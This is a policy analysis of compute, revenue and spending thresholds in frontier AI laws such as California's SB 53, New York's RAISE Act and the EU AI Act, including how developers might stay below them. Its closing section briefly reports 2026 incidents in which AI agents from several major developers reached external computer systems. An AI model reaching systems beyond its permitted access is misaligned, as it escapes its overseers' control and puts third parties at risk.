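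Estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary greatly. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the figure at about sixfold, with wide uncertainty.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
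|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a lasting trend, because within two years, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today would take less compute than the Commission uses to identify a general-purpose model. The estimates probably differ partly because researchers hold different things constant. The compute needed to reach a given score on one benchmark can fall much faster than the compute needed for broad ability. A drafter who needs one number could reasonably plan for three to six, though that estimate will probably be wrong.

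If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations two years from now would match what 4.5 × 10^26 operations can produce today, yet it would be exempt in every American state. A model trained this year with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would still legally be a frontier model, although it would be much less capable than the exempt one. Reason Foundation warns that a static figure will exempt powerful new models in this way while still covering older, inefficient ones.

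The number of covered models will also grow because chips get cheaper and developers' budgets rise. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* reports that Grok 3 became the first model past 10^26 in February 2025. It also reports that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The think tank considers this over-inclusive because legislators had a handful of systems in mind.

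Whether a fixed compute threshold becomes over-inclusive depends on which danger the law is meant to address. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 2030 may be ordinary beside its competitors, but better methods will make it more capable than anything the same compute could produce in 2025. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the model is at least as dangerous as the ones legislators worried about, and the threshold should fall over time. *The Closing Window* takes this view. If the danger lies in abilities nobody has seen before, only the newest and largest models need attention, and the threshold should rise.

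The EU has, in principle, chosen the relative approach. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission states that this level isn't fixed. The state laws are less consistent. They define catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, which would justify lowering the threshold over time, but the term "frontier model" suggests raising it.

Lowering a threshold works only for a limited time. One A100 chip can perform about 10^22 operations in a year at full speed. If the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little over eight years, a single A100 running for a year could train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. If it falls sixfold a year, this would be possible in about five years. No regulator could monitor every training run of that size. *The Closing Window* concludes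 that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible at some point if progress continues.

### Whether less training compute means less risk

If a developer stays below the threshold by training a weaker and so less dangerous model, that serves some of the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to slow the spread of dangerous abilities might welcome it.

However, the benefit is short-lived. Cutting training compute sets a developer back only until better methods make up the difference. This delay is ln(planned compute / actual compute) / ln(r) years, where r is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If r is 3, halving a run's compute sets a developer back about seven and a half months. Stopping at 0.95 × 10^26 instead of 1.05 × 10^26 sets it back less than five weeks, or about three weeks if r is 6.

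Most of the cuts in training compute that a cliff encourages would be small, because a cliff at 10^26 operations probably affects only runs planned at less than about a fifth above the threshold. The public would gain a few weeks' delay in one company's capabilities but lose all the duties that crossing the threshold would have triggered, which would leave it worse off if those duties do any good at all.

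Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that developers might stop training a model to stay under the threshold, leaving it more error-prone and biased than it would have been with more training. This seems unlikely to matter for a run that stops 5% or 10% early, since the model would be almost identical to the fully trained one. Larger cuts could make a model less reliable in everyday use, but the state laws concern catastrophic harm, and a model that makes more mistakes is usually less useful to someone planning an attack.

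The public is worst off if a developer cuts training compute and makes up the lost capability by other means. A distilled model, or one that reasons for longer, can keep the capability that worried legislators without being subject to the duties. Risk can also grow after training compute is counted, because someone can use more inference compute to increase a model's abilities after release without training it further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

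A regulator can't tell from a lower compute figure alone whether staying under the threshold has made anyone safer. It would also need to know how the developer used the money it saved. A company that just trained less has probably produced a slightly weaker model, but one that spent the savings on generating data, distillation and longer reasoning may have a model that is just as capable.

### A filter or a measure of risk

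Dean Ball, who writes the Hyperdimensional newsletter, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. He compared them with the size thresholds in banking law. Banks want to grow, so a rule that penalises growth at least discourages something they would otherwise do. A compute threshold, by contrast, penalises the use of compute, which the whole AI industry is already trying to reduce.

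In Ball's view, this leaves legislators with two bad choices. If they keep raising the threshold to follow the largest models, the law covers only a few big companies that already test their models, while smaller developers it doesn't cover soon reach the same capabilities. If they leave the threshold alone, they eventually regulate much of the industry. He accepted that a threshold could identify the models that the four largest companies would train over the next couple of years, and that governments might use one for reporting. He opposed using it to impose costly duties, and preferred technical standards and amendments to existing law.

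Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply, as Heim and Koessler do, that a threshold is only a first filter before testing, not a measure of risk. An article in Transformer adds that frontier language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear there first. If tests on one generation of models find nothing alarming, the legislature can raise the threshold before the next. To account for reasoning models, the article suggests also counting reinforcement learning or inference compute, or covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold, though it calls this last option "a bit of a fudge".

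That reply works better for the first model with a dangerous ability than for later models that match it with less compute. Even if compute needs fall sixfold a year, the company with the largest run and the newest methods will usually get there first, and a filter will catch its model. But a year or two later, a model trained with a sixth or a thirtieth of the compute can do the same thing. Transformer's article deliberately leaves those later models aside, and Ball's objection is mostly about them.

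The reply also assumes that a second stage exists. In the EU it partly does, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California and New York have no equivalent. A large developer there must assess its own frontier models, but good results don't exempt the developer from its duties, and nobody can extend those duties to a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

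California's legislature knew about this gap. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 before it passed. As Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out, the legislature concedes in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

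## Checking whom a revenue threshold catches and misses

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, regardless of what their models can do. SB 53 therefore spares smaller companies these duties, even though California found that they may come to pose catastrophic risk. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford the duties, but a poor guide to whether it is building something dangerous. Legislators have tried or proposed other financial measures, and each leaves out a different kind of developer.

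### Revenue, AI revenue and AI spending

The state laws count gross revenue from every source, including affiliates' revenue, over the previous calendar year. Large companies' accounts already show this figure, so it is easy to check, but it has no connection to AI. Neil Chilson, who writes the newsletter Out of Control, points out that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems, retailers and manufacturers. Any of them that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would take on the full duties at once.

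Chilson argues that this discourages such companies from building their own models. The effect is probably small, since the compliance costs The Future Society estimates would add less than 2% to the price of a 10^26 run.

The *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal (Anthropic, 2026), would count only "AI-derived revenue", so a retailer's grocery sales would no longer matter. However, its scope provisions don't define the term, and companies could easily make AI revenue hard to separate from other revenue. Suppose a software company charges 10 million subscribers an extra $10 a month for an AI assistant, which brings in $1.2 billion a year. If it drops the extra charge and raises the price of the whole package by $10, it earns the same amount, but its accounts no longer show any AI revenue. A statute would need a rule for deciding how much of the package price counts as AI-derived.

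Legislators can also count what a developer spends, as New York's original RAISE Act did. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, counts all costs "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. It counts them whether the company's accounts treat them as an immediate expense or spread them over several years.

This matters most for chips. If a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips for training and writes them off over five years, it records a cost of $300 million a year, or $900 million over three years. But under the bill's definition, it passes the $1 billion spending threshold as soon as it buys the chips.

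Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, uses a narrower definition in his own draft statute. It would count spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, as recognized under standard American accounting rules. This definition fits companies' existing records better, but companies could dispute which projects are predominantly frontier research. Under the FRONTIER Act's broader list, spending on security and evaluation counts towards the threshold, so a developer that has spent $990 million over three years could cross it by hiring more safety testers.

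### Three developers that are hard to classify

The measures disagree most about developers that are not ordinary AI companies. Suppose three developers have each trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations:

- A retailer has annual revenue of $60 billion and uses its model only in its own business. It spent $400 million on AI last year and $700 million over three years.
- A laboratory had sales of $10 million last year and $15 million over three years. Investors paid for its AI spending, which was $1.5 billion last year and $3 billion over three years.
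- A subsidiary of an industrial group sells $80 million of AI services a year, while the group as a whole has revenue of $40 billion and no other AI business. The subsidiary spent $500 million on AI last year and $1.1 billion over three years.

| Test | Retailer | Laboratory | Subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide revenue above $500 million, with affiliates (California, New York, Illinois) | Caught | Missed | Caught |
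| AI revenue above $500 million | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| FRONTIER Act's large tier: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years | Missed | Missed | Caught |

No test catches all three developers in the table. A test based on AI revenue works for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but it misses all three. The retailer is exempt even though its model may be as capable as the others and it could easily afford to comply.

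The laboratory is the most serious omission from the state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls a similar gap in an earlier federal draft the "Ilya loophole". The name refers to Ilya Sutskever, a founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence (SSI). According to the post, SSI is worth $32 billion and has a website of about 320 words. SSI has published too little for outsiders to tell whether it has passed 10^26 operations.

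If a company like SSI has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations but has little revenue, it faces only the lighter duties in California's law. If it keeps the model for its own research, it has no release to report on and doesn't have to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. The public and the state would therefore learn very little about the company unless something went wrong.

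The LessWrong post argues that the FRONTIER Act closes the loophole, partly because its spending test catches laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets. But the bill's large tier also requires more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so the laboratory in the table, which has spent three times the required amount, would not need a safety framework or an audit. Anthropic's proposal would catch it, because a developer has to meet only one of the two financial tests.

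State law covers the subsidiary through the affiliate rule. Google DeepMind is a real example, since all the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, counts, even though most of it comes from advertising. Anthropic's scope provisions don't mention affiliates, so a statute based on them would need its own affiliate rule. Otherwise a group could divide its AI sales among several companies and keep each one below $500 million.

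### The calendar-year lag

A revenue test based on the previous calendar year can also miss an ordinary AI company that is growing quickly. Suppose a developer that has already passed 10^26 operations has revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027. Throughout 2027, its status under SB 53 depends on the 2026 figure, which is below $500 million, so it becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028.

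If the developer's sales grow at a steady rate, its revenue over the previous twelve months passes $500 million in early February 2027. The developer then has almost eleven months with only the lighter duties. xAI released Grok 4 five months after Grok 3. At that pace, the developer could release two new generations of models before it had to publish a safety framework. Its largest training run would also grow more than fourfold in that time, at the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates.

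Such a developer has almost no reason to hold its revenue down. To stay at $500 million in 2027, it would have to turn away $3.5 billion in sales. Even at a 10% profit margin, it would lose $350 million in profit to avoid a compliance cost of probably a few million. It would also send customers to competitors. The gap in coverage therefore results from how the law measures revenue, and would exist even if no company tried to exploit it.

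Holding revenue down makes more sense for a company that has stopped growing. If a developer expects revenue of $505 million and keeps 20% of it as profit, giving up $5 million in sales costs it $1 million, slightly less than The Future Society's estimate of the cost of compliance. On that estimate, avoiding the threshold saves money if expected revenue is below about $507 million. That limit would be somewhat higher if the company could give up its least profitable sales first. With an illustrative compliance cost of $10 million, the limit would be $550 million.

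A drafter can shorten the lag by testing revenue more often. If SB 53 tested the previous twelve months' revenue on the first day of each month, the fast-growing developer would become large on 1 March 2027, ten months earlier. The FRONTIER Act also tests revenue monthly, but over three years. Monthly tests would add little work for most companies because they already keep monthly accounts. The EU avoids the lag because its duties for systemic-risk models don't depend on revenue.

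### Licensing, partnerships and timing

Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law as allowing a large company to avoid the state duties by licensing a model from another developer. Chilson reads SB 53 the same way, although a reader of his newsletter disputed this for companies that fine-tune a licensed model. The affiliate rule doesn't cover licensing, because a customer doesn't control its supplier.

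Licensing is common but is weak evidence of avoidance. Chilson himself expects companies outside the AI industry to license models with or without SB 53, because training one is expensive and difficult. The public also loses little if the supplier is a large frontier developer, because that developer must publish a framework and assess the model's risks.

The result is worse if the supplier is exempt. Chilson warns that size thresholds can favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to smaller firms. Suppose a bank pays an independent laboratory $300 million to train a model for it. If the laboratory has no other revenue, it stays below the $500 million threshold, and the bank has not trained the model itself. But if the bank paid $600 million in one year, the fee would put the laboratory over the threshold and make it a large frontier developer the following January.

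The bank could instead invest the $600 million in the laboratory's shares, because money from investors isn't revenue. The affiliate rule would then apply only if the investment gave the bank control. The state laws don't specify how large a stake amounts to control, so a bank with 30% of the votes could argue that it doesn't control the laboratory. Ball's draft would treat anyone with at least 25% of the voting interests as an affiliate. A fixed percentage is easier to apply, but it creates another threshold that investors can stay below.

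If the bank also chose the training data, supplied the chips and directed the run, New York could argue that the two acted in concert and were therefore a single developer. Neither Chilson nor the law firms identify a company that has used a partnership in this way.

Universities are another possible partner, because New York exempts their academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. A private university with more than $500 million in income could be a large frontier developer in California if it trained a model for a company. New York's exemption might not cover that project either, because commercial work might not qualify as academic research.

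Companies might also change the timing of their sales. A developer with $450 million in revenue could delay a $100 million contract from December to January and stay below the threshold for another year. Sending the invoice later would probably not be enough, because companies normally record revenue when they deliver a service. The developer would have to delay the work itself, and the $100 million would then add to the next year's total. The affiliate rule has no effect on such delays. There is no documented case of an AI developer doing this, although the listed companies that Gao and colleagues studied seemed to manage the figure that decided their duties.

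SB 53 does not make clear when an acquired laboratory becomes a large developer. Its revenue test is whether a developer "together with its affiliates" had more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. If a company with revenue of $10 billion buys a small laboratory in March 2027, the test could count the 2026 revenue of the laboratory's current affiliates, including the buyer, which would make the laboratory a large developer on the day of the purchase. It could also count only the revenue of companies that were affiliates in 2026, which would postpone the duties until January 2028. The affiliate rule prevents a company from using an acquired laboratory as a permanent way around the threshold, but the second reading leaves an exemption of up to a year. A drafter could close this gap by stating that the test includes the past revenue of anyone who is an affiliate on the date of the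 test.

### The case for exempting small developers

Chilson's main objection is that the exemption contradicts the purpose of the law. If the danger comes from what a model can do, he writes, a 10^26-operation model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". He thinks the risks are small and that SB 53's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of any size, so he is not asking for the heavier duties to apply to everyone. But a legislator who believes the risks are large has even more reason to accept his objection to the exemption.

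Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, defends the $500 million threshold by arguing that it places the heaviest burden on the most powerful companies, whose systems may carry the highest risk. Revenue and capability often go together, because companies with large sales can pay for large training runs. But the revenue threshold matters only for developers that have already passed 10^26 operations. A low-revenue company in that group has paid for training with other money, usually from investors, and its model may be just as capable as a high-revenue company's.

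The better defence of the exemption is that it protects competition, which Chilson accepts as a practical argument. A safety framework costs roughly the same for any developer, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million is almost 3% of revenue for a company with $50 million and 0.07% for one with $2 billion. If the duties kept new companies out, they would protect the largest developers from competition.

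This argument is weaker for companies that can afford to cross the compute threshold. A start-up that has raised $98 million for a training run can probably raise another $1.4 million to comply. The exemption helps the start-up more if compliance delays a release, takes up a few senior researchers' time, or exposes the company to fines. A $1 million fine is 2% of annual revenue for the company with $50 million in revenue.

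California's legislature recognized that small developers could also pose risks. Under the July version of SB 53, if developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it, but could not have extended the law to those developers without new legislation (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Chilson reads the final law's finding about smaller companies as an admission that the exemption is provisional, and advises companies that rely on it to expect it to shrink or disappear.

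This is a reasonable reply to the charge of inconsistency, since a legislature can start with the companies best able to comply. But it doesn't help if a small developer produces a dangerous model before the legislature acts.

### Anthropic's proposals and the start-up objection

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) suggested combining thresholds for computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, revenue and research spending. It gave $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending only as examples. Anthropic gave no figure for compute, and asked start-ups what the thresholds should be.

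The June 2026 framework is more definite. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

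The revenue threshold rose fivefold, as California's did in 2025, and the framework stopped counting revenue from outside AI. A company with $200 million in AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would have met the revenue test suggested in 2025 but is exempt under the 2026 version. Capital spending also no longer counts separately, so a company that builds $2 billion of data centres for other developers would not be covered on that basis.

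The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws. It would cover the hypothetical Company A, which has $2 billion in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, if at least a quarter of that revenue came from AI. It would also be much harder to stay below, because a developer that spends $1 billion a year on AI research would have to keep every model under a size that costs about $10 million to train at Epoch AI's price for Grok 4.

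David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, objected to the lower figure in October 2026, when he responded to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him asking whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

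Sacks had made a related complaint in September, when Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower AI development. Townhall's sympathetic article *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling the two companies that they formed a duopoly and accusing them of wanting their preferred evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". Anthropic does have an interest here, since an established company could absorb the same duties more easily than smaller rivals could.

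The financial tests resolve much of this objection if the bill keeps them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the framework as applying only to the largest developers. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt however much compute it used. The $100 million revenue figure from 2025 would have covered start-ups sooner.

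Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. As chips become cheaper, 10^25 FLOP will exclude fewer companies, and coverage will depend almost entirely on the financial tests. Meanwhile, AI revenue may grow to include most software revenue. A company that sells $600 million of accounting software, with AI in every product, could pass the revenue test without being near the frontier. If it then spent a few million dollars training its own model past 10^25 FLOP, it would owe the same duties as Anthropic.

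Anthropic's proposed yearly review could raise the thresholds before that happened. The FRONTIER Act would require a review at least every two years, but the Commerce Department could only raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, not lower them. This would protect growing software companies, but it would leave the department unable to act if small developers began training dangerous models with less compute. The LessWrong post asks the bill's sponsors to reverse the rule for compute, so that the department could lower that threshold instead.

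## Testing whether AI developers stay below the thresholds

If developers plan models to stay below a threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it and unusually few just above. A researcher could list models by estimated training compute, look for this pattern around 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and compare models planned before each law with those planned afterwards. To establish that a law affected how much compute a developer chose to use, the researcher would also need evidence from documents such as planning memos or emails.

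The dates of the laws limit the comparison. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the largest training runs last about 100 days, so a run started on the day he signed would have finished in January 2026. Models finished earlier can't show how developers responded to the final law, but they could show a response to the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, or to the US executive order of October 2023.

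### Models near each threshold

The most useful public list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations is Epoch AI's, from mid-2025. Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading laboratories, high scorers on benchmarks, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. It found 33 models that it believes passed 10^25 and gives a figure for 25 of them. The table groups those 25 by size.

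| Estimated training compute | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^25 | 6 | Inflection-2, Mistral Large, Pangu Ultra |
| 1.5 to 3 × 10^25 | 7 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large 2 |
| 3 to 6.7 × 10^25 | 10 | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B, GPT-4.5 |
| 6.7 × 10^25 to 10^26 | 0 | |
| 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Above 1.5 × 10^26 | 1 | Grok 3 |

The list has no models between about 6.7 × 10^25 and 10^26, where models should cluster if developers were avoiding the 10^26 threshold. But every model on the list predates SB 53, so it is more useful as a baseline for later comparisons than as a test of the law.

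Six models fall just above the 10^25 threshold, where avoidance should have left a gap. This is only weak evidence against avoidance, because the EU's duties had not begun and some of these developers may not have planned to offer their models in Europe. The list also leaves out models below 10^25, so it can't show whether models cluster just below the threshold. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold, though it can't confidently rule out that they exceed it.

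At least one model came very close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta reportedly used slightly less than that to train its video generator, Movie Gen. A developer avoiding the threshold would train a model of about this size, but a developer unaware of the AI Act might do the same. Meta also trained Llama 3.1-405B with nearly four times the threshold, so it was not keeping all its models below it.

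### Who has crossed 10^26

Published accounts disagree about whether any model has passed the American threshold. Brookings states that no current foundation model meets it, and that 10^26 is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. Even two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, would put the largest runs at only 10^24 operations, but Inflection AI had already reported 10^25 in its announcement of Inflection-2. Brookings also counts five to eight companies as currently covered by SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that no model is large enough.

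The Center for Data Innovation relies on Epoch AI for its claim that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to cross the threshold, so the two sources are not independent. Epoch estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based on the training time, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the run would have used about 1.5 × 10^26, which is still above the threshold. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, exceeds the threshold by a similar margin. Brookings is therefore almost certainly wrong, and xAI has very probably crossed the threshold.

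It is less clear which other companies had crossed the threshold by then. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) said that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major laboratories would probably follow soon. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. It is based on the likely size of Anthropic's earlier models, and Epoch thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

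Epoch's publications support different conclusions about whether GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, exceeded the threshold. The mid-2025 list gives it 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. A few months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) used a figure of about $200 million for the model's pre-training. At Grok 4's price per operation, that would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold.

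Official records provide little evidence of whether developers stay below the thresholds. The short transparency report under SB 53 doesn't have to state the model's training compute. Notifications to the European Commission would show which providers accept that they have passed 10^25, but not whether they have also passed 10^26. None of the analyses above cites such a notification. A published safety framework doesn't necessarily mean that a company has crossed the threshold, since several large developers published frameworks before any law required them.

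Public information has also become scarcer. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, 14 months after the model's release. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would have reached about 3 × 10^27 operations by then. Growth may have slowed, but secrecy probably explains at least part of the gap, because Epoch noted in 2025 that frontier developers were publishing fewer training details.

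### Errors larger than the effect

With a compliance cost of $10 million, the affected range at 10^26 extends to about 1.5 times the threshold. Epoch's estimates are much less precise than that. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, gives 90% intervals for three levels of confidence:

| Label | Size of the possible error | Range for an estimate of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
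| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | 3.3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times higher or lower | 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 times higher or lower | 3.2 × 10^24 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

Suppose ten developers all stopped at 0.95 × 10^26 operations to stay below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. If errors in the "Confident" category follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimates would put only one or two of the ten between 0.8 × 10^26 and 10^26, and four or five above the threshold. A chart of the estimates would show nothing unusual, even though all ten developers had avoided the laws.

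Some of this error would remain even if a researcher knew the number of chips, their type and the exact training time, because the researcher would still have to guess what share of their top speed the chips achieved. Epoch gives a typical range of 30% to 50%. The higher figure implies two-thirds more operations than the lower one, a wider gap than the whole affected range.

When developers publish too little for such a calculation, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from a model's test scores. It fits a curve through models whose scores and compute are both known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's scores. In a check on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, when the model had actually used 7.9 × 10^24.

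The method is also likely to miss the most important kind of avoidance, in which a developer stays below 10^26 and recovers the lost capability through better data or distillation. The resulting model will score like a larger one, so an estimate based on its scores will be too high and may place it above the threshold. Epoch reduces this problem by comparing new models only with relatively efficient older ones. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, so it gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 and says only that they probably passed 10^25.

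An estimator's judgement can affect which side of a threshold a model falls on. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations based on Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch instead recorded 10^25, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 and Epoch assumed that it had used at least as much compute. This assumption is reasonable for a database of industry trends, but in a study of bunching it would move the model to the other side of the EU's threshold.

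A researcher would also have to adjust Epoch's figures to match the law. The database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the EU and the states add it to the total. It also leaves out models that developers have never revealed, such as those they keep for internal use, even though SB 53 can cover them.

### Few models to count

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast could in principle provide the missing baseline, because it ignores any effect of regulation on the number of models. It first projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending on chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release that year and how their training runs will compare in size with the largest, using the pattern from 2010 to 2024. Finally, it counts the models above each threshold.

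Epoch AI ran the forecast under three scenarios. In the median one, about 10 notable models would have passed 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028. The total for 2027 is about 10 if investment levels off, and about 80 if it booms and more companies train very large models. If researchers counted 25 models in 2027 instead of 30, they couldn't tell whether five developers might have stopped short because of the law, since 25 is well within the range that Epoch expects without any response to regulation.

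Few models would be missing from the range just above the threshold, even if every developer in that range avoided it. Suppose developers planned 20 new models above 10^26 in a year, with the same number in each doubling of training compute up to 2.5 × 10^27. At The Future Society's estimate of compliance cost, the affected range extends to 1.17 times the threshold and would contain only one of these models. With a $10 million compliance cost, the range would contain two or three. Small runs are more common than large ones, so the true numbers could be somewhat higher, but researchers would still be trying to detect the absence of a handful of models using compute estimates that can be off by a factor of three or more.

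A better test would need the developers' own compute figures. With exact counts for every large run, researchers could see whether models cluster between 0.9 × 10^26 and 10^26, though they would still have to find out what caused any cluster.

### GPT-5 as a false alarm

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times more training compute than the one before, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI therefore seems to have compensated for a smaller training run with better methods, which is how critics of compute thresholds predict developers would stay below them.

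Epoch gives a technical and commercial explanation that doesn't involve regulation. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training, the later stages. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more compute in post-training to teach models to reason. Epoch estimates that these methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could perform as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

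OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time. Epoch thinks OpenAI couldn't delay because of competition from Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as "a big disaster".

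The timing also makes avoidance unlikely. No American law imposed duties at 10^26 when OpenAI released GPT-5, because President Trump had revoked the federal order in January and California had not yet enacted SB 53. The size of the reduction doesn't suggest avoidance either. At Grok 4's price, the $22 million in Epoch's illustration buys about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. That isn't an estimate for GPT-5, but a developer trying to stay below 10^26 would have no reason to cut so far, and the figure is still too high to avoid the EU's duties.

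Epoch is inferring OpenAI's motives from outside, so its account could be wrong or incomplete, but it fits the rest of the industry. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6.3 × 10^25 operations. Many leading models were therefore well below 10^26 for reasons that probably had little to do with the threshold.

Comparing models from before and after SB 53 could be misleading, because the size of training runs can change for reasons unrelated to the law. If developers keep getting more from smaller runs in 2026, the share of new models below 10^26 could rise even if no developer is responding to the law. A general move to larger runs could instead hide a few developers that deliberately kept their models below the threshold. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once it had worked out how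 to scale up post-training.

### What developers have said

As far as the public record shows, no developer has said that a legal threshold changed a training plan, and no study has found such a change. The warnings from Cohere and the observers Brookings cites are predictions.

No company has admitted to limiting its training to stay below a threshold, but this is only weak evidence that none has done so. A company that shortened a training run to avoid safety duties would have little reason to announce it. But companies and trade groups that opposed these laws had good reason to tell legislators if the thresholds were already forcing developers to train worse models, and the objections to SB 53 from three trade groups were about fines and trade secrets.

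Better evidence might come from a lawsuit, an investigation or an employee. New York's definition covers intended compute, so a company could have to produce its plans in a dispute about an abandoned training run, although regulators would first need a reason to ask for them.

### The 2026 incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached external computer systems. All four companies have revenue far above $500 million, counting affiliates, so the revenue exemption in the state laws doesn't explain these failures. A lower threshold would have extended the laws to smaller developers but changed nothing for these four.

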